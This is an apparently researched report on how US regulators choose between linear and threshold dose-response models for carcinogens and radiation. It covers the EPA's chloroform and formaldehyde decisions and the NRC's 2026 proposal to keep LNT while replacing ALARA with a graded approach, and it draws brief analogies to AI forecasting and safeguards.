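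SARI and the XLNT Foundation (2017), two groups that oppose LNT, asked EPA to adopt this model in *Radiation Hormesis Should be the Basis for Establishing Radiation Protection Standards*. They cited a 2010 experiment on mutations in fruit flies, but acknowledged that the National Academies and most other advisory bodies endorse LNT. A fall in mutations in flies is some evidence that low doses can stimulate defences. Before basing a standard on it, regulators would need to know that these defences stay active through years of exposure and reduce cancer in people, including people whose defences are weak. A small reduction in cancer would also be as hard to detect as a small increase.

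### One framework for cancer and other diseases

US regulators have long built assumptions about mechanism into their procedures. For most carcinogens, EPA assumes no threshold and estimates the risk at low doses. For other effects, it assumes something like a threshold and divides a dose from the low end of the data by uncertainty factors, such as the tenfold allowance for differences among people. The result is a reference dose, which EPA considers free of appreciable risk, but the method does not estimate the risk at that dose or any other. At a 1999 workshop that Bogdanffy (2001) describes, participants from government, industry and universities broadly agreed, though not unanimously, that the science supported one set of principles for all toxic effects.

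*Science and Decisions* (2009), a National Research Council report, called the separation between cancer and non-cancer assessments artificial and proposed replacing it. It argued that background disease and differences among people can make a population's response linear at low doses even when each person has a threshold, and gave fine particles as an example. For chemicals that cause cancer through mutations, it assumed that individuals have no threshold either. It also criticised the cancer calculations for in effect assuming that everyone is equally susceptible.

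Under the committee's scheme, assessors would start from a linear model for the population and abandon it only if they had enough evidence that the substance adds little to existing exposures or disease. They could abandon it for xenon, which acts as an anaesthetic at a concentration of 70%. Ordinary air contains less than a hundred-thousandth of 1%, and nobody in the general population is already partly anaesthetised. Carbon monoxide, however, ties up about 0.5% of the haemoglobin in an average person's blood, and at 2 to 6% people with heart disease have more chest pain. Because heart disease is common and the margin is narrow, the committee would consider a linear model for this gas. The committee also wanted to redefine the reference dose as one that carries a stated risk, such as 1 in 100,000, with a stated confidence.

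Almost all of the 17 experts at a 2007 workshop, reported by White and colleagues, already favoured part of this approach, preferring linear extrapolation for both cancer and other diseases. A small minority had reservations because of repair and reversibility. Several participants also served on the committee. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam, two of whom worked at EPA, praised the committee for bringing cancer and other effects together, but advised caution about its use of lognormal distributions where it expected a nonlinear population curve.

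Rhomberg and colleagues, who included consultants and a scientist from Dow Chemical, were much more hostile. They feared that assigning some risk of serious disease to every low dose would destroy the credibility of risk analysis. They agreed with the committee that a curve can be linear near zero without being straight up to the observed data. The linear part might begin far below the lowest tested dose and have a much smaller slope. They complained that the committee had offered few ideas for estimating that slope. This is a serious gap, because a regulator who knows only that the slope is above zero cannot tell whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

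The proposal continued to influence research. A later National Academies review of EPA's chemical assessments cited the committee's call for a unified framework. *A unified probabilistic framework for dose–response assessment of human health effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) presents a method for calculating the dose at which a chosen share of people would suffer an effect of a chosen size. In its examples, with the share set at 1%, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for that dose was 40 to 60 times the lower end.

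By contrast, EPA's 2025 draft on formaldehyde uses a threshold approach based on irritation. EPA still concludes that high enough exposure over a long enough time can cause cancer in people, but gives no separate estimate of that risk. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA, 2026) objected that EPA gave no linear cancer estimate and removed the factor for differences among people. It also pointed out that the revision was not based on new science.

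### Whether the mechanism still holds

Formaldehyde is a difficult case because it may cause tumours through more than one mechanism. At the concentrations that gave rats nasal tumours, the gas kills cells, and the regrowth that follows could explain much of the steep rise in tumours between 6 and 15 ppm. But formaldehyde also reacts with DNA, whether or not cells die. Even if we could fully explain the tumours at high doses, we would not know whether a weaker process, with an effect too small to notice in the experiment, causes most of the risk at 0.05 ppm.

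A known biological mechanism can justify the shape of a dose-response curve at doses too low for tumour counts to do so, but only if the same mechanism operates at those doses. Toxicologists can check this at some of those doses by measuring cell death or DNA damage. AI forecasters have to make a similar assumption when they extrapolate from small neural networks to larger ones. Even if researchers find mechanistic precursors of an ability in small networks, larger ones may acquire it through a different mechanism.

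## How do chemical regulators choose a model when the science is undecided?

Regulators often have to set limits on a chemical before anyone knows how it acts at low doses. US agencies use default assumptions, which are inferences they announce in advance and apply when the evidence is inconclusive. For chemicals that cause cancer, EPA's best-known default is a straight line from the point of departure to zero. Most of the debate is about how much evidence should be enough to abandon this default.

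### Inference guidelines

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government: Managing the Process*, published by the National Research Council in 1983, distinguished risk assessment, the scientific work of estimating a risk, from risk management, the decision about what to do, which also depends on the law and on costs. But data cannot fill every gap in an assessment. An assessor with tumour counts from rats must make assumptions about whether rats predict effects in people and about the shape of the dose-response curve below the tested doses. An assessor who chose these assumptions case by case could, deliberately or not, influence the result. As EPA recounts in its 2005 cancer guidelines, the Council therefore recommended that agencies write "inference guidelines" to make assessments consistent and keep them separate from management decisions. EPA began work in 1984 and issued its first five sets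 in 1986, including one for carcinogens.

EPA describes a default assumption as partly scientific inference and partly policy. For example, it assumes that a chemical that causes tumours in animals may also cause cancer in people. The scientific basis is that nearly all known human carcinogens also cause cancer in animals in adequate tests. That doesn't show that every animal carcinogen threatens people, and EPA accepts that some kidney tumours in male rats have no human counterpart. As a policy to protect health, EPA treats animal tumours as relevant until somebody shows otherwise. It considers this policy necessary because nobody tests chemicals for carcinogenicity on people.

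The Council returned to the subject in 1994, in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*. It endorsed defaults as a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty about models, but it wanted EPA to state clearly what would justify abandoning one, because it feared that ad hoc departures would damage the credibility of assessments. Its committee could not agree on a test for departures. One proposal was to judge a departure by whether it was scientifically plausible and also tended to protect public health while the science was uncertain, and the other emphasised scientific plausibility alone.

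Suppose toxicologists think a threshold model is twice as likely to be right as a linear one, and the linear model gives a risk of 1 in 1,000 at some dose. Two regulators who accept these odds could choose different models solely because they disagree about which mistake is worse. One who looked only at plausibility would probably adopt the threshold model and treat the dose as safe. One who also wanted to protect health would probably keep the linear model, since it is still plausible and using the threshold model would let people receive more of the chemical.

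One test treats the risk as zero, which ignores a real chance of harm, since the risk averaged over the two models is 1 in 3,000. The other, a protective test, could keep the default in place almost regardless of the evidence if applied strictly, because a linear curve is nearly always plausible at doses nobody can test. The committee left the criteria to EPA as a matter of policy.

### The 2005 procedure

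Under EPA's guidelines, assessors now start with a critical analysis of all the relevant evidence and use a default only where that evidence is missing or inadequate. Previously, they started from the defaults and looked for reasons to depart from them. The guidelines cover chemicals and similar agents. For radiation, EPA relies on a separate series of reports from the National Academies.

In the critical analysis, assessors weigh human studies, animal tests, the chemical's structure and laboratory work on how it acts. They summarise their conclusions in a narrative with one of five standard descriptions, which range from "Carcinogenic to Humans" to "Not Likely to Be Carcinogenic to Humans". A chemical can have more than one description, for example if it causes cancer when people inhale it but not when they swallow it.

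Next, assessors try to establish the mode of action for each type of tumour. They propose a sequence of key events, check it against experiments, and consider whether a different sequence could explain the same tumours. They also consider whether the proposed sequence would occur in people, including children and others who may be especially sensitive.

The third step is to fit a curve to the data and find the point of departure. EPA generally uses the lower 95% confidence limit on the dose that produces a chosen response, often 10%, so sparse data lead to a lower, more cautious starting point. Assessors may miss a bend in the curve at the lowest doses if the chosen response is too high, but if it is far below the data, the result depends heavily on which formula they fitted. For tumour data, EPA prescribes one standard fitting procedure instead of letting assessors choose among several curves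 or combine them, to keep assessments comparable.

If the data come from animals, assessors also have to convert the dose to a human equivalent. Larger animals have slower metabolisms for their weight, so by default EPA scales the total daily dose with body weight to the power of ¾. The dose per kilogram therefore scales with body weight to the power of −¼. For a 350-gram rat and a 70-kilogram person, the conversion factor is (0.35/70)^¼, or about 0.27, so a dose of 38 milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg) in the rat is equivalent to about 10 mg/kg in the person.

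The last step is to extrapolate below the point of departure. EPA prefers a full biological model of how the chemical causes cancer, but such models need extensive data, and no standard ones existed when it wrote the guidelines. Assessors therefore usually choose between a straight line to zero and a nonlinear method, the reference-dose calculation that EPA already used for effects other than cancer, based on what they concluded about the mode of action.

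| What assessors conclude about the mode of action | Extrapolation |
|---|---|
| Not enough evidence to establish one | Linear, by default |
| The chemical reacts with DNA and directly causes mutations | Linear, on the evidence |
| People's existing exposure is already near doses that trigger key events | Linear, on the evidence |
| Established, not linear at low doses, and no sign of mutagenic or similar activity | Nonlinear |
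| One mode is linear and another is not, in different organs or at different doses | Both |
| Rival accounts have strong biological support and scientists have reached no consensus | Both, at the assessors' discretion |

The third row follows Crump and colleagues' argument about chemicals that add to a process already under way. The fifth covers chemicals that cause tumours mainly by killing cells at high doses but also cause some mutations at doses too low to kill cells.

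Under the new order of work, assessors must examine the evidence before they can use a default, and explain why the evidence falls short. But if they cannot establish a mode of action, they use the linear default, so anyone who wants a nonlinear curve still has to prove the case for it. EPA said that chemicals and decisions vary too much for step-by-step criteria, so it declined to write them and left independent expert panels to judge whether a departure from the default is scientifically defensible. The guidelines also don't legally bind EPA. The Council's request for clear criteria was therefore only partly met.

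### One chemical, two answers

Suppose a chemical's point of departure is 10 mg/kg of body weight a day, the dose at which the added risk is 10%. The linear method divides the risk by the dose, which gives a slope of 0.01 per mg/kg a day. The nonlinear method uses the usual uncertainty factors, which multiply to 100.

| | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.000001 / 0.01 | 10 / 100 |
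| Resulting daily dose | 0.0001 mg/kg | 0.1 mg/kg |
| Amount for a 70-kilogram adult | 0.007 mg | 7 mg |
| Added risk at that dose if the straight line is right | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

The nonlinear method allows a thousand times more of the chemical than the linear method. If the true curve has a threshold above 0.1 mg/kg, both doses are harmless and the linear limit is needlessly strict. If the straight line is right, the dose allowed by the nonlinear method carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the upper end of the range that EPA typically aims for.

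The size of the gap doesn't depend on the chemical. If T is the target risk and U the product of the uncertainty factors, the nonlinear dose divided by the linear one is

0.1 / (T × U).

If both methods start from the same point of departure, it doesn't affect the ratio between their results. With a target risk of 1 in 10,000, the gap shrinks from a thousandfold to tenfold, and another uncertainty factor of ten would close it. The thousandfold difference therefore comes from numbers that regulators chose, although biological evidence is supposed to determine which method they use. In practice, the gap may also be narrower because the nonlinear method may start from an earlier effect, such as cell damage, that occurs at lower doses than tumours.

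Statistical caution matters little compared with the choice of model. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations Stage 2 Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts Rule* (2006) gives two dose-response slopes for each of four chemicals that form when waterworks disinfect water, one calculated from the lower confidence limit and one from the central estimate. The two slopes differ by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2.

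The two methods give different answers for dibromochloromethane, one of the four. EPA (1998) classed it as only a possible human carcinogen, because tumours had increased in one of the two species tested but not the other. It set the health goal at 0.06 milligrams per litre (mg/L) of water, based on liver damage and an extra safety factor of ten for possible cancer. On the linear estimate in the 2006 rule, a one-in-a-million cancer risk corresponds to 0.0009 mg/L, so water that just met the goal would carry a risk of about 70 in a million.

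### Chloroform

Chloroform forms in tap water when chlorine added to kill microbes reacts with organic matter. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA sets a health goal for such a contaminant at a level with no known or expected harm and an adequate margin of safety. The goal isn't binding, but EPA also sets an enforceable limit as close to it as technology and cost allow. EPA had long set the goal at zero for known and probable carcinogens because any exposure might carry some risk. In 1994 it proposed a goal of zero for chloroform. Male rats given chloroform in their drinking water had developed more kidney tumours as the dose rose, and EPA didn't know enough about how chloroform caused them to depart from the linear default.

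Over the next four years, researchers published more than 30 toxicological studies of chloroform, and a panel of ten scientists reviewed the evidence in a project EPA co-sponsored. In March 1998 EPA announced that it accepted the argument based on cell death and regrowth, along with a nonlinear approach. It suggested a goal of 0.3 mg/L, based on liver damage in dogs.

That figure assumed that people get 80% of their chloroform from drinking water. EPA then reconsidered, because people also inhale chloroform and absorb it through the skin, and frequent swimmers may receive a great deal this way. If drinking water may account for only 20% of the safe dose, the goal falls to 0.07 mg/L. For a 70-kilogram adult who drinks two litres a day, both figures correspond to a total safe dose of about 0.01 mg/kg per day, so the fourfold change in the goal came from the assumption about exposure and not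 from the toxicology.

Some commenters on the plan argued that the evidence for a threshold was too weak, that EPA had ignored human data, and that cell death and regrowth did not explain the kidney tumours. They also pointed out that chloroform occurs in water alongside other carcinogens that do cause mutations. Others found it illogical to set a goal of 0.3 mg/L when the enforceable limit for chloroform and three related chemicals combined was to be 0.08 mg/L.

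EPA disagreed with the scientific objections and affirmed that the nonlinear approach was the most appropriate, but in December 1998 it set the goal at zero as an "interim risk-management decision". It wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board and the groups that had negotiated the rule before breaking with a long-standing policy, but Congress had set a deadline of November 1998. EPA also noted that the enforceable limit would be 0.08 mg/L under either method, so the choice would not change what waterworks had to do.

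Two industry groups, the Chlorine Chemistry Council and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, sued EPA, and in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000) a federal appeals court struck down the zero goal. According to EPA's *Removal of the Maximum Contaminant Level Goal for Chloroform* (2000), the court found that the agency had not used the best available, peer-reviewed science, which the Act requires. *Court Overrules U.S. EPA's Standard Setting Procedure*, in the trade magazine Water & Wastes Digest, reports that the court also called the rule arbitrary and capricious. EPA removed the goal that May but kept the rest of the rule. In the 2006 rule it set a new goal of 0.07 mg/L.

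Linear defaults remained lawful after the case. EPA lost because it kept the default for reasons of procedure and policy after concluding that the evidence justified a departure. Under a law that requires the best available science, an agency can use a default to fill a gap in the evidence, but it has little ground for keeping the default once it says the gap has closed. The ruling might also make agencies more reluctant to announce such a conclusion before they are ready to act on it.

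In the same 1998 rule, EPA kept the linear default and a goal of zero for dichloroacetic acid, another by-product of chlorination, because no one had convincingly explained how it causes tumours. Several commenters had argued that the chemical doesn't cause cancer by damaging DNA and that a goal of zero was therefore wrong. EPA conceded that direct damage to DNA might not be important at low doses, but held that ruling out mutation was not enough to justify dropping the default. Researchers had a well-supported explanation for chloroform, but the mode of action of dichloroacetic acid remained unclear.

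### Formaldehyde

The dispute over formaldehyde tests the same rules on a chemical that may cause tumours through more than one mechanism. In August 2024 EPA's chemical assessment programme published a linear estimate of the gas's cancer risk, which the agency used in a final risk evaluation in January 2025. Under a new administration, EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) proposed in December 2025 to replace that estimate with the limit based on irritation. The agency still holds that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk and is continuing work on a rule to control it.

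EPA's main scientific support is a 2024 report from its Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals. The committee wrote that most of the information it had heard favoured a threshold approach, and advised against using the linear estimate. Many of its members thought that formaldehyde causes cancer mainly through mechanisms that don't directly damage DNA, and that a limit based on those mechanisms would also protect people against any others. The committee suggested irritation as a possible starting point, reasoning that preventing it would prevent the effects that follow, including cancer. According to EPA, its leadership at the time directed staff to use the linear estimate anyway.

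California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) also cites peer review, pointing out that the 2024 assessment went through a seven-step process that included a review by the National Academies. EPA replies that the Academies' panel did not independently assess the hazard or recommend alternative values, whereas EPA's own committees examined the studies in detail. EPA also considers further peer review of the new draft unnecessary because the draft carries out what earlier reviewers recommended.

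The new point of departure comes from four controlled experiments in which volunteers breathed formaldehyde. Because the data come from people, EPA does not need an uncertainty factor for differences between animals and humans. EPA also reduced its usual allowance for differences among people, reasoning that the gas irritates tissue on contact, so how quickly someone's body absorbs or breaks it down matters little. The consultancy CIRS Group's *U.S. EPA Releases Draft Update on Formaldehyde Risk Calculation, Seeks Public Comments* gives the result as 0.3 ppm with an uncertainty factor of 1, which leaves no margin below the point of departure.

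The volunteer experiments show what concentration of formaldehyde irritates people, but they were too short to show whether years of exposure at that concentration cause cancer. On that question, EPA relies on the argument that irritation comes first. The rat study is consistent with this argument, but the absence of tumours in some groups does not rule out a small risk. If we again ignore the differences between rats and people, the earlier straight line through the rat data gives a risk of 5 in 10,000 at 0.3 ppm, which is five times the upper end of EPA's usual target range.

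Under EPA's 2005 guidelines, departing from linear extrapolation requires an established mode of action that is not linear at low doses, and no mutagenic or similar activity. If a chemical has such a mode of action but also shows signs of mutagenicity, assessors can either justify concluding that mutations don't matter at low doses or report both the linear and the nonlinear result. Formaldehyde seems a good candidate for reporting both, since it reacts with DNA and EPA's reviewers disagree about how much that matters. The 2025 draft reports only the nonlinear result, so readers cannot tell from it how much risk would remain at 0.3 ppm if the committee's view of the mechanism were wrong.

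For chloroform, EPA accepted a new mode of action after four years of research but kept the default. For formaldehyde, it is proposing to abandon the default without new research, by giving one set of reviewers more weight than another. Opponents can argue that policy drove the change, and EPA says much the same about the earlier decision to use the linear estimate. Public comment closed on 2 February 2026. Mondaq's *EPA Draft Risk Calculation of Formaldehyde Marks Potential Shift in Regulatory Priorities*, a legal analysis published after that date, describes the draft as still under consideration.

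### The case for and against defaults

Critics object that defaults make policy choices look like science. For most chemicals, a stated risk of 1 in 100,000 depends partly on a decision to draw a straight line, even though it looks like a measurement. EPA concedes that when assessors use only one set of procedures, the officials who act on the result may struggle to tell how cautious it is. It therefore encourages assessors to show the results of well-supported alternatives and to state which defaults they used.

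Defenders can answer that assessors would have to make assumptions even if EPA had no defaults. Each assessor would choose a curve for each chemical, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the choice reflected the evidence or a desired result. A default at least puts the policy in a public document, where people can argue about it before they know which chemicals it will affect. But this helps only if the agency applies the rule consistently, which is why the 1994 committee worried about ad hoc departures.

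A second objection is that defaults overstate risk, especially when cautious choices compound. Assessors may start from an unusually sensitive animal strain, pick the steepest of several slopes, and extend a straight line across several orders of magnitude. Exaggerated fears can also do harm. In its 1998 rule, EPA avoided calling chlorine a contaminant because it worried that waterworks would then hesitate to use enough to control dangerous microbes.

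However, the defaults don't always err on the side of caution. EPA notes that an assessment can understate the risk if, for example, it relies on studies of healthy workers, who may be less sensitive than the general population. Standard animal tests also begin several weeks after birth, so they miss early exposure, which can carry about ten times the risk of an equally long exposure later in life. EPA acknowledges that the linear default may not fully protect people whose genes or illnesses make them more sensitive. The overall estimate for a particular chemical could be too high or too low, though for most chemicals the long straight-line extrapolation probably has the largest effect.

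The 1994 committee also wanted EPA's principles to make the process predictable and to encourage research. A manufacturer that knows what EPA will assume can estimate the limit and identify evidence that might change it. Because a successful case for a nonlinear curve can raise the permitted dose a thousandfold, the manufacturer may find it worth paying for studies of how a chemical acts at low doses. The chloroform studies of the 1990s may have been done for this reason, but EPA's account doesn't include the researchers' motives.

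The incentive favours research that might justify a higher limit, so someone other than the manufacturer has to check it. If a threshold were the default, people exposed to the chemical would have to show that low doses do harm, and they rarely have the money for such studies. The incentive also depends on EPA changing its method when, and only when, the evidence changes. In 1998 EPA withheld the nonlinear goal for chloroform even though it accepted the evidence, and the industry had to go to court. If the formaldehyde draft becomes final, companies may conclude that they can gain as much from a change of administration as from new research.

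## What happened when US radiation regulators reconsidered the no-threshold model?

US radiation regulators have also come under pressure to abandon a linear default, but they responded differently from EPA. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors and most civilian uses of radioactive material, proposed to keep the linear no-threshold model. It also proposed to drop the best-known rule that follows from the model, which requires licensees to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

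### From a straight line to ALARA

According to Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*, the linear no-threshold (LNT) model has been the foundation of radiation protection since the 1950s. The main human evidence came from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, whose cancer rates rose with dose. Nobody could observe the effects of much lower doses, so regulators extended the trend in a straight line to zero.

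The commission last rewrote its standards in 1991. According to its proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), it said then that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, or whether the risk is proportional to dose if they do. It adopted LNT as a matter of policy because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold. LNT was therefore a default assumption, much like EPA's straight line for carcinogens.

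ALARA came from the same reasoning. In 1959 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most countries follow, recommended keeping doses as low as practicable. US regulators introduced ALARA in 1971. Dose limits set a maximum, and ALARA requires licensees to go below it where they reasonably can.

A little algebra shows how the rule follows from the model. Suppose each unit of dose adds a risk β of fatal cancer, society will pay v to prevent one death, and keeping a worker's dose down to d costs C(d). The total burden is

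C(d) + vβd.

It is smallest at the dose where removing one more unit would cost exactly vβ. Under LNT, β is the same at every dose, so removing a unit is worth up to vβ however low the dose already is. If there were a threshold, removing dose below it would save nobody, and a licensee could stop there. ALARA therefore depends on both LNT and a judgement about how much to spend on safety. It also lets a licensee stop when removing another unit would cost more than vβ, because spending more than that is not reasonable.

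### Where fixed limits are enough

Regulators do accept thresholds for some other kinds of radiation harm. Skin burns and similar injuries, known as tissue effects, appear only when a dose damages many cells at once. Researchers can observe the thresholds for these effects, so a regulator can set a limit somewhat below the threshold and be confident that nobody under the limit will be injured. Further reductions would bring no benefit. The commission's limit on skin doses works this way.

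A higher radiation dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe, and no one has found a dose below which the chance is zero. A limit for cancer therefore marks a level of risk that the regulator considers acceptable. The commission set its 1991 limit for workers so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in other industries.

Scientists sometimes move an effect from one group to the other. Cataracts used to be a standard example of a tissue effect, and ICRP still gives a nominal threshold of 500 milligray (mGy) for the lens of the eye. (The gray measures absorbed energy. For X-rays and gamma rays to the whole body, one milligray counts as one millisievert.) Some recent research suggests that cataracts may occur by chance, like cancer, or have a lower threshold than previously thought. The commission now proposes to delete them from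 its examples of threshold effects but would keep the same limit for the eye.

### The evidence near the low end

In the survivor data, deaths from all solid cancers combined rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, random variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect, according to an ICRP assessment that the commission quotes. The survivors also received their dose in an instant, whereas a nuclear worker may accumulate the same amount over decades. Because cells have more time to repair damage when exposure is slow, ICRP halves the slope of the line at low doses and low dose rates, but the line still runs straight to zero.

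The International Nuclear Workers Study, or INWORKS, examines slow exposure directly. In 2023 the epidemiologist David Richardson and colleagues reported in the BMJ on 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray of cumulative dose (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). The estimate was 112% per gray (45% to 180%) when the researchers used only doses from 0 to 100 milligrays.

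Few workers receive a whole gray. At 100 mGy, the first estimate implies a 5% higher death rate from solid cancer, and the second implies an 11% higher rate. Since about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, that is very roughly one or two extra deaths per 100 workers with that dose. The low-dose estimate is a serious problem for the idea of a threshold near 100 mGy, because the death rate should not rise with dose below a threshold.

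The study cannot settle what happens at a few milligray, because a threshold at, say, 5 mGy would barely change the slope between 0 and 100 mGy. It also does not establish that the curve is steeper at low doses, since the two confidence intervals overlap widely.

Richardson and colleagues' estimate changed only modestly when they left out lung cancer and cancer of the lining of the lung. This makes it less likely that the result arose because workers with higher doses also smoked more or had more exposure to asbestos. Radiation from medical scans and natural sources, which workplace dosimeters don't record, could produce a false slope only if it tended to be higher in workers with higher recorded doses. Another large project, the Million Person Study of American workers and veterans, is still under way. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), in Nuclear News, says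 that results so far from both studies support a linear association for some cancers even at low doses.

Critics of LNT also point to DNA repair and the body's other defences, and the commission accepts that a straight line doesn't fully account for them. In 2012, however, its staff thought that repair was probably imperfect at low doses and that a single track of radiation could probably do harm. They also saw no reason why the body's later defences against tumours would work differently on those caused by radiation.

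The commission is right that the margin of error at low doses includes zero risk, but this is a weaker point because the margin also extends upward, as it did in the nuclear-worker data that the National Research Council reviewed in 2006.

### Petitions, an executive order and a memo

In February 2015 the commission received three petitions to stop basing its standards on LNT. The proposed changes included doubling the annual limit for workers from 50 to 100 millisieverts, raising the public limit from 1 to 100 millisieverts, and ending the lower limits for pregnant women and children. The petitioners relied heavily on hormesis, the idea that low doses are beneficial.

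The commission denied the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence for hormesis and noted that none of the authoritative scientific bodies supported using it in regulation. The petitioners had also wanted to abolish ALARA, and some commenters complained that it cost too much and held back the nuclear industry. The commission replied that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose.

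President Trump reopened the question in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which directed the commission to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed limits. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the order's criticism that LNT and ALARA lead to "irrational results", such as protecting people against doses below natural levels.

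That complaint has some force as an argument about priorities, but it is a poor argument against LNT. The average American receives about 6.2 millisieverts a year from natural and human-made sources, so spending heavily to avoid a small fraction of that may seem odd. But if natural radiation already causes some cancers, a little more radiation should cause a few more. Crump and colleagues made the same argument about chemicals that add to an existing process.

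The Energy Department, whose rules cover its own reactors and those that contractors run for it, acted first. The order had not told the department to change those rules, but Energy Secretary Chris Wright removed ALARA in a January 2026 memorandum, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports. Zhang adds that the department did so without a public rulemaking process. The commission, by contrast, has to publish a proposal, explain it and take comments, so others can inspect its reasoning.

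### The model stays and the duty changes

The commission decided that no alternative to LNT has enough scientific support or is ready for use in regulation. It also rejected fixed limits for cancer like those for tissue effects, because nobody has established a threshold on which to base them. It cited a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that if a threshold exists, it is no higher than 10 millisieverts. The commission's annual limit for workers is 50 millisieverts. If it had set that limit at a threshold, it might have had to tighten it fivefold, which the critics of LNT were not asking for.

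After keeping the model, the commission turned to ALARA. It stands by its 2021 description of what the rule requires, but now says that in practice licensees have come to feel obliged to reduce doses by any available means, whether or not it is worth the cost. It blames vague wording and fear of enforcement. As evidence, it says that companies differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and generally spend well above the commission's own benchmark. But companies may spend some of that money for other reasons, such as to keep a skilled welder from reaching the annual limit halfway through a repair.

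The commission proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which specific duties begin at specific doses. The worker levels in the table are the commission's examples, and its guidance would provide the details.

| Who is exposed | Dose per year | What would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Above 1 millisievert | Radiation training |
| Workers | Above 5 | Monitoring of each worker's dose |
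| Workers | Above 50 | Only with a planned extension, up to 100 in one year and 250 over five |
| Public | Below 0.25 | No need to analyse or reduce the dose further |
| Public | 0.25 to 1 | Reductions if they are worth the cost |
| Public | Above 1 | Prohibited unless the commission approves a higher limit |

These steps are thresholds only in the policy sense. The commission has decided that a licensee need not do anything more below 0.25 millisieverts, but it does not claim that this dose is harmless.

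The commission uses the linear no-threshold model (LNT) to estimate the harm. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) reports the commission's calculation that 1 millisievert a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. The proposal would also raise the level for radioactive releases from 0.1 to 0.25 millisieverts a year. According to Nuclear News, the commission puts the added risk over 70 years at 0.04 deaths per 100 people at the old level and 0.09 at the new one. All three estimates of added risk fit one straight line through zero, with about 5 deaths per 100,000 people for each millisievert. The risk at the new level would be nine times the upper end of the range that EPA usually aims for with chemicals.

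The same line underlies the financial test for further precautions. For doses below the worker limit, licensees could argue that another precaution costs too much, and Zhang cites the commission's example of a reasonable price, $5,200 per person-rem. A person-rem is 10 millisieverts to one person, or the same total spread across several people, so the price is $520 per millisievert. At 5 deaths per 100,000, that is about $10 million per death prevented. Suppose a shield costs $100,000 and would spare each of ten workers 10 millisieverts. Avoiding that dose is valued at $52,000, so the licensee could leave the shield out.

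Adding doses together this way makes sense only if a millisievert does the same harm no matter who receives it or how little other radiation they get. If there is a threshold, a total made up of many tiny doses might represent no harm. The graded approach therefore still depends on LNT. Its financial test is close to what ALARA was supposed to be, and the commission says it wants to restore ALARA's original intent.

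The proposal still uses LNT, because the commission offers no other curve and a line that reaches zero risk only at zero dose is LNT. The wording makes this less clear than the arithmetic does, since the commission says it will use "selected aspects" of the linear model rather than strictly follow LNT, with its emphasis on the lack of a threshold. The proposal does change how much of the predicted risk a licensee must try to remove.

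EPA did the reverse with chloroform in 1998, when it accepted a new model but for a time kept the old health goal. Both cases show that a dose-response curve does not by itself determine a rule. A regulator also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, who has to justify a precaution or its absence, and when to stop. People who disagree about those questions can end up arguing about the curve, as happened in the executive order. Anyone who sets safeguards for AI models likewise has to decide what duties should follow from a forecast of danger.

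### Costs and objections

The commission estimates that the changes would save the industry $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and the commission itself $704,000. Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering programme at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that these savings were "quite small" and could disappear if workers demanded more pay for higher doses. Pappas compares them with the price of a nuclear plant, which can exceed $30 billion.

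The savings also look small when compared with the commission's own valuation of radiation dose, $520 per millisievert. At that rate, savings of about $10.5 million a year are worth roughly 20,000 millisieverts a year, added up over everyone exposed. If the rule raised total doses by more than that, it would do more harm than good by this measure. Under the linear no-threshold model, that amount corresponds to one extra cancer death a year.

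Supporters expect the main benefits to come from new reactors. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the commission's chairman, expects little change at existing plants but faster design of small new reactors. Nieh compares ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule telling motorists to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the country urgently needs more electricity, partly for AI data centres.

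The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear group quoted in TMIA's *DOE memo on ALARA*, says that ALARA often pushes doses down to a twenty-fifth of what other rules treat as safe, which makes licensing slower and more expensive. If the rule does hold back new reactors, the savings could be much larger than the commission's estimate. The commission suggests that ALARA, by discouraging nuclear power, may do more harm to society than the low doses themselves, but it gives no figure for that harm.

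Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, supports replacing ALARA with definite numbers because people disagree about what is reasonable. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University, a member of ICRP, also favours a graded approach but suspects that parts of the proposal merely introduce "a different type of subjectivity". She would start monitoring individual workers at 1 millisievert a year instead of 5.

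Opponents fear that doses will rise towards the limits. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, argues that ALARA has kept exposures very low and that companies would lose their incentive to maintain the practices behind this. Bahadori is similarly not sure that ALARA levels for public exposure, now well below 0.25 millisieverts a year, will stay there without pressure from the regulator. The present objective for waste water from reactors is 0.03 millisieverts a year.

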